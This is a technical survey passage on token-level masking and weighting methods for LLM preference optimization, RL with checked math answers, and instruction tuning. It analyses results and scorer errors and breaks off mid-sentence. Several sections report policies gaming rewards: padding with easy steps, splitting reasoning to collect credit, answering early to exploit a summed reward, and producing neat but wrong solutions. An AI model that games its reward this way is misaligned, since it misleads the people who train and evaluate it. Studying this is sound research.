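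The random control scored only 21%, but it was not a fair comparison. The paper describes drawing the weights themselves at random from −0.5 to 1.5, so about a quarter would be negative, which reverses the update on those tokens. Equal weights are the better control, and they scored 74.9%.

*TGDPO* (2025) also takes token rewards from a DPO-trained model, but uses them to set how far the policy may move from the reference model at each token. A token in the rejected response counts as dispreferred if its reward is negative, and the reward determines how strongly training acts on it.

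*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) combines masking with a reference model larger than the policy. The method keeps the 40% of tokens where the two models differ most in the direction of the label. On Arena-Hard, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy scored 13.4% with DPO and 22.5% with this method and a 10-billion-parameter reference model. Learning from the larger model without a mask gave 20.3%, so most of the gain came from the larger model and about 2 points came from selecting tokens. With a reference model of the policy's own size, the method scored 14.5%.

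### Choosing tokens from the model's own signals

A second model takes time to train and run. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, instead keep the tokens to which the policy gives a below-average probability for that response. Their reason is that these tokens have the largest gradients, as the following identity suggests:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\| = \frac{\|\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y_t)\|}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}$$

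A small denominator makes the gradient large, and measurements during training showed that the two were strongly related. The rule kept about 40% of tokens at first and 45% to 49% by the end.

Applying the rule to SimPO raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard from 13.8% to 16.9%. The score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct barely changed, from 32.6% to 32.8%. A random mask of the same size did worse than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, so the choice of tokens mattered.

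Masking by confidence removes the penalty from confident errors, such as "medicine" in the rejected Curie answer. Plain DPO would correct such a token only weakly, because the gradient at the model's output is proportional to one minus the token's probability. At 99%, the gradient is a fiftieth of what it would be at 50%. ConfPO removes this weak correction, which may be the only direct one the error receives.

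*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) learns the mask during training. Small added layers take the reference model's internal state at each token as input and output a weight, which is often exactly zero. The preference loss trains these layers together with the policy. One version uses the same weights for the reward and the drift penalty, and another learns separate weights for each.

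The mask learns from the loss, so it favours whatever helps separate preferred from rejected responses. That could include a superficial feature such as tone, and no outside evidence about quality would correct the mask.

SparsePO's results were mixed. On reasoning and instruction tests with automatically checked answers, a 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 7.22 before any preference training, 6.65 after SparsePO and 5.74 after DPO. DPO solved more problems than SparsePO on one of two coding benchmarks. The learned masks for code contained few zeros, which makes sense because almost any wrong token can stop a program from running.

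### What to do with text that both responses share

When the same text appears in different contexts in the two responses, DPO's upward and downward pushes on its probability only partly cancel. Ambiguity awareness optimization (AAO) lowers the weight of any token that closely matches one in the other response. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out that AAO compares tokens without their context. If the preferred Curie answer mentioned her work in battlefield medicine, AAO would treat the wrong "medicine" in the rejected answer as shared text and penalize it less.

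GAW-PO compares gradients instead, which do depend on context. For each rejected token, it takes the inner product of that token's gradient with the gradient of the preferred response, and with the average gradient over all preferred responses in the dataset. The larger of the two is the token's score $s_t$, and the penalty on the token gets the weight

$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

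A high score means that penalising the token would undo some of what the preferred responses teach. The weights on rejected tokens lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so every rejected token keeps part of its penalty. Preferred responses keep their full weight. Computing the scores took 63 GPU hours, compared with about 40 for one training run, but the scores can be reused for many runs.

GAW-PO reduces the penalty on whatever the preferred responses support, even when it is wrong. That would include the claim about medicine if many of them repeated it.

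Dutulescu and colleagues separated the effect of the weights' size from that of their placement. At a very low $\beta$ of 0.002, the model trained with DPO lost almost all of its ability on their benchmarks, while the one trained with GAW-PO averaged 47.8. The average was 45.7 when every rejected token got the same weight of 0.489, the mean of GAW-PO's weights, and 44.5 when the weights were random with about the same mean. Weaker penalties alone therefore prevented most of the collapse. GAW-PO's placement of the weights added about 2 points over uniform weights, and more than half of that came from a single coding benchmark.

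OTPO, which weights tokens by optimal transport, does the opposite of AAO. It matches tokens in the two responses by the similarity of their internal representations and gives more weight to tokens with a close counterpart. This compares the responses where they address the same point and discounts a digression that appears in only one. The two methods may conflict less than this suggests, because "medicine" and "chemistry" are probably close counterparts in the context of the two Curie answers, so OTPO would emphasise the words that make one answer wrong. But a false claim that appears only in the rejected answer has no counterpart, so OTPO would tend to reduce its penalty.

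### When language models grade language models

Other language models judged most of the wins above. GPT-4o graded SePO, and GPT-4 Turbo graded ConfPO on AlpacaEval 2. Language models also produced the preference labels in UltraFeedback, which both methods used for training. If the grader and the labels both favor confident, well-formatted answers, for example, then a mask that concentrates training on those features will raise the win rate whether or not the answers improve. The risk is greater for SePO because its scorer was trained on the same labels.

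Mask-DPO's gain was about four times as large when measured by the checker that built its training pairs as when measured by the other checker, but both ranked Mask-DPO above DPO and DPO above the untrained model. A grader related to the one used in training may therefore rank methods more reliably than it measures the differences between them.

Dutulescu and colleagues retrained several methods from the same 7-billion-parameter model and tested them on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers, so they didn't need language-model graders. TI-DPO, which is included in the table, weights tokens by how strongly the model's output depends on them.

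| Method | Average score | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.86 | – |
| DPO | 41.02 | 0.000002 |
| AAO | 40.52 | 0.000002 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | 0.000005 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | 0.000002 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 | 0.00001 |

Two of the four weighting methods did worse than plain DPO. GAW-PO's lead of about 1 point is hard to interpret because it trained at five times DPO's learning rate. In a separate comparison at equal learning rates, the two methods performed similarly when $\beta$ was high, and GAW-PO did clearly better only when $\beta$ was 0.01 or lower. Its best result in that comparison was higher than DPO's best at any $\beta$.

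TIS-DPO beats DPO by only 0.3 points on these benchmarks, which test mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge, compared with 22 points on the safety test. The two results are compatible, because a model can become much safer without getting better at any of these tasks, but they show that a large gain on one narrow judgement doesn't necessarily carry over to other abilities.

The comparison also leaves out Mask-DPO, SePO and ConfPO, the methods that remove tokens completely. They might have done worse, since SePO was weakest in mathematics and coding, and Mask-DPO lowered its model's score on MATH from 52.7 to 47.7.

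## Masking steps in reinforcement learning with checked answers

In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. This outcome check is nearly always right about the answer, whereas a preference label can be wrong about a whole response. But the check does not evaluate the steps, and GRPO still applies the result to all of them.

Five of the methods below add a process reward model to rate the steps. They differ in whether the step ratings or the answer check takes priority when the two conflict. All five relied mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, so any systematic errors in that model could affect all of their results.

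### Sound steps in failed solutions and faulty steps in correct ones

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the solution.

They also used 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, to test whether these openings were useful. On eight problems, a model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. However, it continued each opening 32 times, so it had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would have a 94% chance of failing 32 times in a row, but an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The extra attempts alone could therefore explain much of the result.

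Solutions with correct answers can also contain faulty steps. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude check 2,000 sampled solutions by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the solutions with correct answers. In one puzzle about finding a counterfeit coin, the mathematics model proposed weighing coins of 1 and 2 grams against coins of 3 and 5 grams. That weighing is useless because the two sides differ even if every coin is genuine, but the model still correctly answered that the minimum was two weighings.

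If $\alpha$ is the probability of valid reasoning and $\epsilon$ is the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer, the expected reward is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \approx \alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)$$

The second term is the reward for flawed reasoning. If 26% of correct solutions contain flawed reasoning, this term makes up about a quarter of the policy's total reward.

The share of correct answers that involve a misreading depends on the task. Cho and colleagues checked a model's correct answers to questions about images. When the image contained a lot of text and the question took several steps, the model had misread something in 35% of them. The rate was 5% when the model only had to find one value in such an image, because misreading that value usually makes the answer wrong.

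### Dropping whole solutions

PROF, the method in *Beyond Correctness*, uses step scores to decide which whole solutions to train on:

1. The policy writes $n$ solutions, and the outcome check sorts them into correct and incorrect.
2. The scorer rates each step, and PROF averages the ratings for each solution. It deducts points if a solution has only one step or too many.
3. PROF keeps $m$ solutions, with the numbers of correct and incorrect ones as equal as possible. It keeps the correct solutions with the highest averages. One variant, PROF-BOTH, keeps the incorrect solutions with the lowest averages, while PROF-POS picks them at random.
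4. GRPO trains on the kept solutions, using only the outcome as the reward.

The resulting mask is all ones or all zeros for each solution, so it can't exempt the correct early steps of a failed solution from the penalty without also exempting the error that follows.

The balancing rule also limits the scorer's influence on hard problems. Suppose PROF keeps eight of 16 solutions. If 12 are correct, it drops the eight correct ones with the lowest scores. If only four are correct, it keeps all four, no matter how faulty their steps are.

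When PROF dropped the lower-scoring half of the solutions with correct answers in the sample that Claude had checked, it removed 66% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would remove 50%. The flawed share of the kept solutions was therefore about 18%, a modest drop from 26%, and about two thirds of the dropped solutions were sound.

Ye and colleagues compared PROF with adding the average step score to the outcome reward. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

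| Policy | GRPO | Step scores added | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

PROF generates more solutions than it trains on, which takes extra computation. It still improved the 7-billion-parameter model more than GRPO did when both methods used the same amount of computation.

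Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct test solutions from the model trained with GRPO and 6% of those from the model trained with PROF. Both figures are far below the original 26%, although that figure may come from different problems. Training on outcomes alone may therefore remove most flawed reasoning, and PROF's filter may remove only a little more.

### Dropping parts of correct responses

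Cho and colleagues' method, GRIT, masks the parts of correct responses where the policy's attention to the image was both weak and scattered. It measures attention with five of the model's 784 attention heads, the components that determine which earlier content influences each new token. Cho and colleagues first kept the 50 heads that attended most to the image, then chose the five whose focus moved most from token to token.

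This score measures the model's attention to the image, not whether the text is true. Attention was weaker and more scattered on average for misread text, but also for some accurate text, since many words don't describe the image at all. GRIT masks up to a quarter of the tokens in every correct response, even though most correct responses contain no misreading, so most of the tokens it masks are probably sound, though these only lose their reward.

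On the benchmark where GRIT's mask had raised accuracy to 74.9%, adding a reward for well-focused attention raised it to 77.7%. Only correct answers can earn this reward, so it can't make up for a wrong answer.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, mask the outcome advantage around tool calls. Their policy answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of an image. TACO stops the policy just before the call and makes it answer, then asks for its answer again after it has seen the result. The outcome check marks both answers, and the mask depends on how they compare:

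| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Parts that receive the outcome advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | The whole response |
| Correct | Wrong | The code and the reasoning after it |
| Correct | Correct | The reasoning before the call |
| Wrong | Wrong | The reasoning before the call |

An unnecessary call thus loses its share of the reward, and a reasonable attempt on a hard question avoids the penalty. TACO adds a smaller second reward based on the difference between the two marks, but turns it off when the call made the answer worse.

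The mask doesn't use a learned scorer, so it has no learned blind spots. It can still be wrong about a single call. If the policy guesses correctly before making a useful call, the call looks unnecessary and loses its reward.

The full method averaged 72.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 70.0% without the mask. Performance fell further, to 67.5%, when the second reward was the sum of the two marks instead of their difference. The policy could then get more reward by writing its answer early enough for the first test to detect it. Its reward rose quickly at first but ended below that of standard GRPO. Adding intermediate scores to the reward can therefore encourage a policy to game the reward, even when the scores come from the true answer.

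*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also uses the outcome check in place of a learned scorer. Reasoning models often state an answer, keep thinking and then change it. If the first answer was right and the last is wrong, the method rewards the reasoning that led to the right answer and penalises what followed. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average from 57.0% to 57.5% with GRPO, and from 58.1% to 59.5% with a variant of GRPO. The method avoids a learned scorer's errors, but it can only score reasoning that leads to a stated answer.

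### Crediting the steps before the first error

VPPO, the method in *Save the Good Prefix*, leaves correct solutions alone and splits each failed one at its first error. The policy numbers its steps, and the first step with a score below 0.8 counts as the error. Liu and colleagues chose this threshold because it worked best on ProcessBench.

VPPO gives each token of a correct solution a value of 1. In a failed solution, tokens before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO averages these values within each solution, averages the results across the group, and subtracts that group average from every token's value.

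Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, and the opening before the first error makes up a third of each failed solution. The group average is $(2 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.5/3)/8 = 0.375$. Correct solutions get +0.625 on every token, and failed ones get +0.125 before the error and −0.375 from the error onwards. If four of the eight are correct, the average rises to 0.583, and the openings of failed solutions are penalized, at −0.083.

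For an instruction-tuned model, Liu and colleagues set such negative values to zero. The opening then gets either credit or no update, so VPPO acts as a mask on easier problems.

A missed error does more harm under VPPO than under a mask. If the scorer misses the first faulty step in the example with two correct solutions, VPPO rewards that step, whereas a mask would only remove its penalty. A false alarm does less harm, because the steps after it get the same negative advantage as under GRPO.

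When VPPO rewarded the whole opening, the policy also learned to exploit the credit by splitting its reasoning into many small steps, which put more text before the first detected error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding credit from the last part of the opening, a stretch as long as the prompt.

With that change, VPPO raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 33.7% to 35.4% for a 4-billion-parameter base model, and from 36.6% to 38.0% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The gain was larger when the model had many attempts. With 128 attempts per AIME problem, the larger model solved 59.9% of the problems after training with VPPO and 53.3% after training with GRPO. This fits the method's aim of preserving promising approaches that happened to fail.

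### When every solution fails

If all solutions in a group fail, their rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from the outcome. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that this happened on 46% of the problems in MATH for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and on 83% of those in a harder set. VeriGate uses step scores only for these groups. In a group with both correct and failed solutions, it is identical to GRPO.

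For step $j$ of solution $i$, which has $S_i$ steps with scores $r_{i,k}$, VeriGate adds up the scores from that step to the end:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all these sums in the group. A step therefore gets credit for its own quality and the quality of what follows it.

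Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if every $c_{i,j}$ rises by the same amount, and argue that this makes the scores harder to exploit. But this protection doesn't cover a scorer that rates every step too high. Adding $b$ to each step score adds $b$ times the number of remaining steps to $c_{i,j}$, so the increase is larger for early steps and long solutions. For example, if every step scores 0.5, the sum for the first step is 4 in an eight-step solution but 2 in a four-step solution. The policy could therefore gain by adding steps.

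The gate also gives the scorer control on harder problems, where it is probably least reliable. In the same study, step scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions got low scores.

VeriGate raised the smaller model's average on six benchmarks from 24.8% to 27.8% and a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 42.0% to 43.6%. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC.

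Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use step scores in every group but limit their effect. Their method, PROGRS, combines the step scores into one score $S_i$ per solution, with a deduction for sharp changes between neighbouring steps. For a failed solution, it then subtracts the average score of the failed solutions in the group:

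$$A_i^{\text{final}} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,(S_i - \bar{S}_{\text{failed}})$$

In one example, a well-written but wrong solution scored 0.736, and the failed solutions averaged 0.643. Its bonus was therefore the difference, 0.093, times $\lambda$ instead of 0.736 times $\lambda$. A correct solution keeps its full score as a bonus.

With centring, the outcome usually determines whether a solution's advantage is positive or negative, but not always. If one of eight solutions is correct, each failed one has an outcome advantage of −0.378. With $\lambda$ at 1, a failed solution that scored 0.4 above the average of the failures would get a small positive advantage. If all eight fail, the step scores alone determine the advantages, as in VeriGate.

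Uncentred bonuses push the policy towards failing more often, because the average gradient over failed solutions points that way. Centring removes this push, so it changes the average update. The paper argues that centring reduces noise without changing the average update, because the gradients of sampled solutions average to zero. That is true across all solutions, but not across the failed ones alone, since the policy affects which solutions fail.

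On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 74.9% with PROGRS, 67.8% without centring and 68.4% with outcome rewards alone. Across all six benchmarks, removing either centring or the deduction for sharp changes lowered scores by about 3 points. The advantage was less clear at 7 billion parameters, where PROGRS did better on MATH-500 but scored 57.0% on AMC, compared with 66.0% for an outcome-only baseline.

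### Adding step scores to the reward

The simplest way to use step scores is to add their average to the outcome reward. This did worse than plain GRPO for all three policies in the PROF experiments and for all three in the VPPO experiments, where the gap was 1.4 to 3.1 points. Ye and colleagues observed that the policy's answers became long and repetitive. A policy can raise its average step score by adding easy steps that are certain to be correct, even if they don't help solve the problem.

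The evidence in *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) is less negative. Adding the average score raised accuracy on MATH from 61.2% to 64.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 69.8% to 71.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The outcome reward included a penalty for long answers, which may have prevented the padding. Even so, the larger model did worse than one trained with GRPO on the 2024 AIME when given many attempts.

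PRPO itself gives each part of a solution its own score. It splits the text at points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token, then adds a rescaled step score to the outcome advantage:

$$A_t = \frac{r_t - 0.5}{0.289} + (R - \bar{R})$$

Here $r_t$ is the step score of the part that contains token $t$, $R$ is the outcome reward and $\bar{R}$ is the group average. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A part with a score of 0.9 in a failed solution then gets $1.38 - 0.5 = +0.88$, so the step score turns a penalty into a reward, which a mask can't do.

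PRPO scored 64.4% on MATH with the smaller model and 72.0% with the larger one, about 0.5 to 1 point higher than simply adding the average.

Step scores can do much more harm when they are the only reward. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the product of its step scores, it averaged 10.0% over the six benchmarks, compared with 24.8% for GRPO. On grade-school problems, it scored 31%, compared with 71% for GRPO. The model had learned to write neatly structured solutions with serious errors. These solutions averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training but 0.03 from a second process reward model. At 7 billion parameters, the same reward lowered the score by only about 1 point.

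Ding and colleagues saw a different collapse when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on step scores alone. Its answers became shorter until they were meaningless strings. They hypothesize that below-average scores on early text can outweigh a high score later, but their proof is incomplete. For example, if 40 tokens have an advantage of −0.1 each and the next has +1, the total is −3, so training would make the policy less likely to reach the good step.

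Including the outcome did not always prevent collapse. When Ding and colleagues rescaled step scores by each group's mean and spread instead of using fixed values, accuracy rose at first and then fell to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. The unsupervised scorer from Gadetsky and colleagues did not cause collapse even when used alone.

Dropping can also do worse than adding. In a comparison with four solutions per problem, Rezaei Ravari and colleagues found that discarding solutions with low or unstable step scores averaged 27.1%, against 34.4% for PROGRS. But PROF generates extra solutions to replace those it drops, and it ranks correct and incorrect ones separately. Ye and colleagues found that their filter did worst when it ranked them together, because it removed too many incorrect solutions.

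### What a scorer error costs

The cost of an error depends on which judgement sets the direction of the update.

| Method | Judgement that sets the direction | Scorer misses an error in a failed solution | Scorer rates a sound step bad in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROF | Outcome | The solution may lose its whole penalty | The solution may lose its whole reward |
| GRIT | Outcome | No effect | The step loses its reward |
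| TACO (no learned scorer) | Mostly outcome | A bad tool call may lose its penalty | A useful tool call may lose its reward |
| VPPO | Scorer before the first error in a failed solution, outcome elsewhere | The faulty step may gain a reward | No effect |
| VeriGate | Outcome, or scorer if every solution fails | No effect, or a possible reward if every solution fails | No effect |
| PROGRS | Usually outcome, or scorer if every solution fails | A smaller penalty, or a possible reward | A smaller bonus |
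| PRPO | Whichever is stronger | The faulty step may gain a reward | The sound step may be penalised |

For GRIT and TACO, the last two columns describe mistakes by the attention score and the test answers.

Dropping text is safest in correct solutions. If the scorer misses a faulty step there, the step keeps only the reward GRPO would have given it. In failed solutions, missing a faulty step removes the penalty GRPO would have applied, or turns it into a reward. This matches the results for the LLaMA policy, which came from a different model family than the scorer. PROF-POS, which uses the scorer only on correct solutions, did 1.8 points better than GRPO. PROF-BOTH, which also uses it on failed ones, did 0.9 points worse, and adding the scores lowered performance by 7.9 points.

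### Weaker scorers and random filters

Ye and colleagues also repeated the experiment on their 7-billion-parameter policy with a weaker scorer of 1.5 billion parameters. The average for PROF-BOTH fell from 51.7% to 50.5%, but PROF-POS rose from 50.6% to 51.0%. Both stayed above GRPO's 49.9%. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that PROF is robust, but the differences are so small that the experiment may not be able to detect the effect of scorer quality. A random filter that also balanced correct and incorrect solutions did only slightly better than GRPO, so the step scores seem to help.

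Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate still did better than GRPO on most benchmarks when it used Math-Shepherd, a weaker scorer. Their main experiments did not include a control with random step scores.

GRIT has the clearest random control. On a second benchmark of text in images, its mask raised accuracy from 19.6% to 24.0%, while a random mask gave 19.5%. PRPO tests random places to divide the text, but not random scores. Its accuracy on MATH was 2.4% with random divisions and 29.8% with equal-length parts, both far below GRPO's 61.2%. So when a method adds step scores to the reward, putting them in the wrong place can be worse than not using them.

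The main experiments for VPPO and PROGRS include neither a weaker scorer nor a random control. For VPPO, a useful control would reward a random opening of the same length, because early steps are more likely to be sound regardless of how the scorer rates them. TACO's main experiments don't include a random mask, so part of its 2-point gain from masking could come from training on fewer tokens.

Swapping in a weaker scorer is also a limited test of blind spots, because its extra mistakes may be scattered. A stronger scorer that always accepts the same faulty step could do more damage.

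## Masking tokens when the model learns by imitation

Preference pairs and answer checks produce both good and bad labels. In imitation, the policy learns to raise the probability of every token in the example texts, so each token implicitly has a good label. The scorer can overrule that label only by dropping a token it rates bad.

As with correct solutions in GRPO, missing an error does relatively little harm, because the policy learns the error much as it would have without a mask. Dropping good text can do more harm. For example, a policy might assign a high probability to "medicine" as the field of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, when the training example correctly has "chemistry". Training on "chemistry" lowers the probability of "medicine", because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1. If the scorer makes the same mistake as the policy and drops "chemistry", the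 policy misses this correction. Masking can therefore cause entrenchment in imitation too, even though imitation has no penalties to remove.

The scorers in this setting also mostly estimate whether the policy has anything to learn from a token, and rarely assess whether the token is true.

### Rho-1 and excess loss

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tracked this loss while a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical web pages. The loss fell clearly for only 26% of tokens. It was low throughout for 51%, and stayed high or rose for the rest.

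To find the tokens worth training on, they trained a scorer on half a billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematical text. A token's score is its excess loss, meaning the policy's loss minus the scorer's:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(y_t) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{scorer}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the scorer gives it 0.6, the excess loss is 1.79. The excess loss is close to zero for a word that both models predict easily and for a random string that neither can predict. Rho-1 trains only on the tokens with the highest excess loss, keeping 60% of tokens for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 70% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

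The smaller model averaged 38.1% accuracy on nine mathematics tests, compared with 21.6% after training on every token of the same web pages. The larger model averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. Some of this gain may come from the chosen text, which influenced the mask but was not used when training on every token. In settings without such text, Lin and colleagues report average improvements of at most 3.3%.

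Researchers later applied similar scores to instruction tuning, where a policy imitates example answers to instructions, and to distillation, where it learns from a teacher model.

### How Token Cleaning scores a token

Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, worked on instruction tuning with 50,000 examples. They first train the base model on 10,000 of them in the ordinary way, and the result is the scorer. A token's score is the logarithm of how much this warm-up raised its probability:

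$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{scorer}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This score has the same form as the DPO log-ratio, but the scorer learned from examples instead of preferences. The method ranks all tokens in the dataset together and keeps the top 60%. The cutoff was between about 0.0003 and 0.001, so a token stays in training if the warm-up raised its probability by even 0.1%.

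This scorer learns the consistent errors in its training data, as does a DPO scorer trained on the pairs it filters. If many examples repeat a false claim, the tokens of that claim score well, and a correct statement that contradicts it may score badly.

The method has two versions. In the first, the scorer stays fixed, and the base model trains on the tokens the scorer selects. In the second, Pang and colleagues divide the data into five equal parts and use the first part for the warm-up. The scorer then selects tokens from the next part and trains on them, and the updated scorer does the same with each remaining part. After the last part, the scorer is the finished policy.

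### The error bound

Pang and colleagues assume that every token is truly either informative or uninformative. Let $\eta$ be the share of tokens that training treats wrongly. Ordinary training keeps everything, so $\eta$ is then the share of uninformative tokens. With $M$ tokens, their theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained model's error rate on informative tokens is at most

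$$\eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}}$$

A mask that keeps a share $r$ of the tokens changes $\eta$ to $\hat\eta$, but it also reduces $M$ to $rM$, which makes the second term larger. The bound for masked training is the lower of the two when

$$\eta - \hat\eta \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{r}} - 1\right)$$

For a million tokens, $\delta = 0.05$ and $r = 0.6$, the square root is 0.00296 and the bracket is 0.291. The mask therefore has to reduce the noise rate by only 0.00086, or about 0.09 percentage points. The experiments used about 16 million response tokens, which lowers the required reduction to about 0.02 percentage points.

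This determines how accurate the scorer must be. If a share $u$ of the dropped tokens is truly uninformative, dropping 40% of all tokens corrects a fraction $0.4u$ of the labels and makes a fraction $0.4(1-u)$ wrong. The noise rate falls by $0.4(2u-1)$, so with a million tokens $u$ must be at least 50.1%, close to the earlier threshold of one half for dropping a label.

The real requirement is probably stricter. The proof assumes that tokens are independent and that each context has exactly one correct next token. It also uses an inequality that holds only for a model chosen before seeing the data, but the trained model is chosen using the data. A corrected bound would include a term for the model's flexibility, so losing tokens would raise the bound more. A lower upper bound also doesn't guarantee a lower error. Pang and colleagues have no token labels to measure $\eta$ or $\hat\eta$, so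 their experiments test whether the mask helps, but not whether the theorem explains why.

### Results on three models

The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks. The Rho-style mask uses the same scorer but keeps 60% of the tokens in each example instead of 60% of the tokens across the whole dataset.

| Training | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.19 | 50.37 | 53.91 |
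| All tokens | 49.87 | 56.70 | 54.64 |
| Random 60% | 49.43 | 56.57 | 54.54 |
| Rho-style mask | 51.46 | 58.55 | 54.53 |
| Fixed scorer | 51.98 | 58.90 | 55.18 |
| Updated scorer | 53.00 | 59.20 | 54.95 |

The Mistral averages here are recalculated from the seven benchmark scores, because several of the paper's printed averages don't match those scores. The paper prints 53.60 for the Rho-style mask and 54.12 for training on all tokens. The recalculated gap is only 0.1 points, but the Rho-style mask still doesn't beat training on all tokens or using a random mask on this model.

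On the two LLaMA models, the random mask did slightly worse than training on all tokens, so the gains there come from the choice of tokens. On the 3-billion-parameter model with the fixed scorer, dropping only the lowest-scoring tenth of tokens raised the average to 51.0 and gave more than half of the gain from dropping 40%.

About two thirds of the updated scorer's gain over ordinary training on this model came from the benchmarks TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and TydiQA, which has questions in several languages. Updating the scorer also meant training in stages, and the comparison includes no model trained in the same stages on every token, so staging may explain some of the extra point over the fixed scorer.

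Pang and colleagues argue for ranking tokens across the whole dataset because a poor example may contain nothing useful, while almost every token in a good one may be worth keeping. The fixed scorer, which ranks this way, beat the Rho-style mask on all three models in the table. But the lead was small, and it reversed on the 3-billion-parameter model when both methods kept half the tokens (51.9 against 52.1).

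### A stronger scorer gave a weaker policy

For the 3-billion-parameter model, Pang and colleagues also tried LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct as the scorer. It averaged 52.89 on the benchmarks, compared with 48.79 for the warm-up model. But the policy trained on the tokens it selected averaged 49.0, lower than the policies trained on all tokens or on a random 60% of them.

The largest drop was on TydiQA, where the policy scored 39.17 with the new scorer, 52.60 with the warm-up scorer and 49.60 without a mask. The larger model itself scored only 21.63 on TydiQA, so this drop doesn't show that being better at a task makes a model a worse scorer for it. The other six benchmarks are better evidence, because the larger model outperformed the warm-up model on all of them, yet the policy did worse on five when the larger model was the scorer.

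Pang and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be no better than the warm-up model on the kinds of text in their dataset. The log-ratio may also be part of the problem. The warm-up model differs from the base model only in what it learned from 10,000 similar examples, so its scores reflect that learning. The larger model differs from the base model in size and in all of its later training, and its scores combine the effects of both.

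### Do weak areas get weaker?

The updated scorer trains on its own selections, which could reinforce its mistakes. Pang and colleagues predict a Matthew effect, in which skills that the scorer starts out good at improve and the weak ones deteriorate. These are the scores of the 3-billion-parameter model after each round of selection:

| Benchmark | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
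| TruthfulQA | 45.46 | 46.67 | 48.91 | 51.07 |
| TydiQA | 50.05 | 53.18 | 54.36 | 56.38 |
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 57.31 | 56.89 | 56.43 | 56.18 |

They interpret the decline on MMLU as the poor getting poorer. The drop is only 1.13 points and leaves the score about level with the base model's 56.29. MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, so each score has a margin of about 0.8 points from sampling error alone.

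Even so, the decline is probably real. It appeared at all seven keep rates they tried on this model, and it was largest, at 1.8 points, at the lowest rate, 30%. At a keep rate of 90%, it was 0.3 points. Dropping more tokens therefore seems to make the model lose some factual knowledge.

The evidence for their explanation is much weaker. In their theory, the warm-up makes the model worse in its weak areas, and the scorer then selects badly there. But the warm-up raised the MMLU score from 56.29 to 56.93. The pattern also changes between models. MMLU fell by 0.6 points on the 8-billion-parameter model and stayed flat on Mistral. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, rose on the smallest model and fell by 2.6 points on the 8-billion-parameter one, though the test is small enough that these changes could be chance. The results fit a slight loss of knowledge during selective training better than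 they fit a self-confirming loop.

### Distillation on the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the policy is a student that writes its own responses, and a teacher model, usually larger or further trained, computes the probability of each token in them. In the common version, the advantage of a token is

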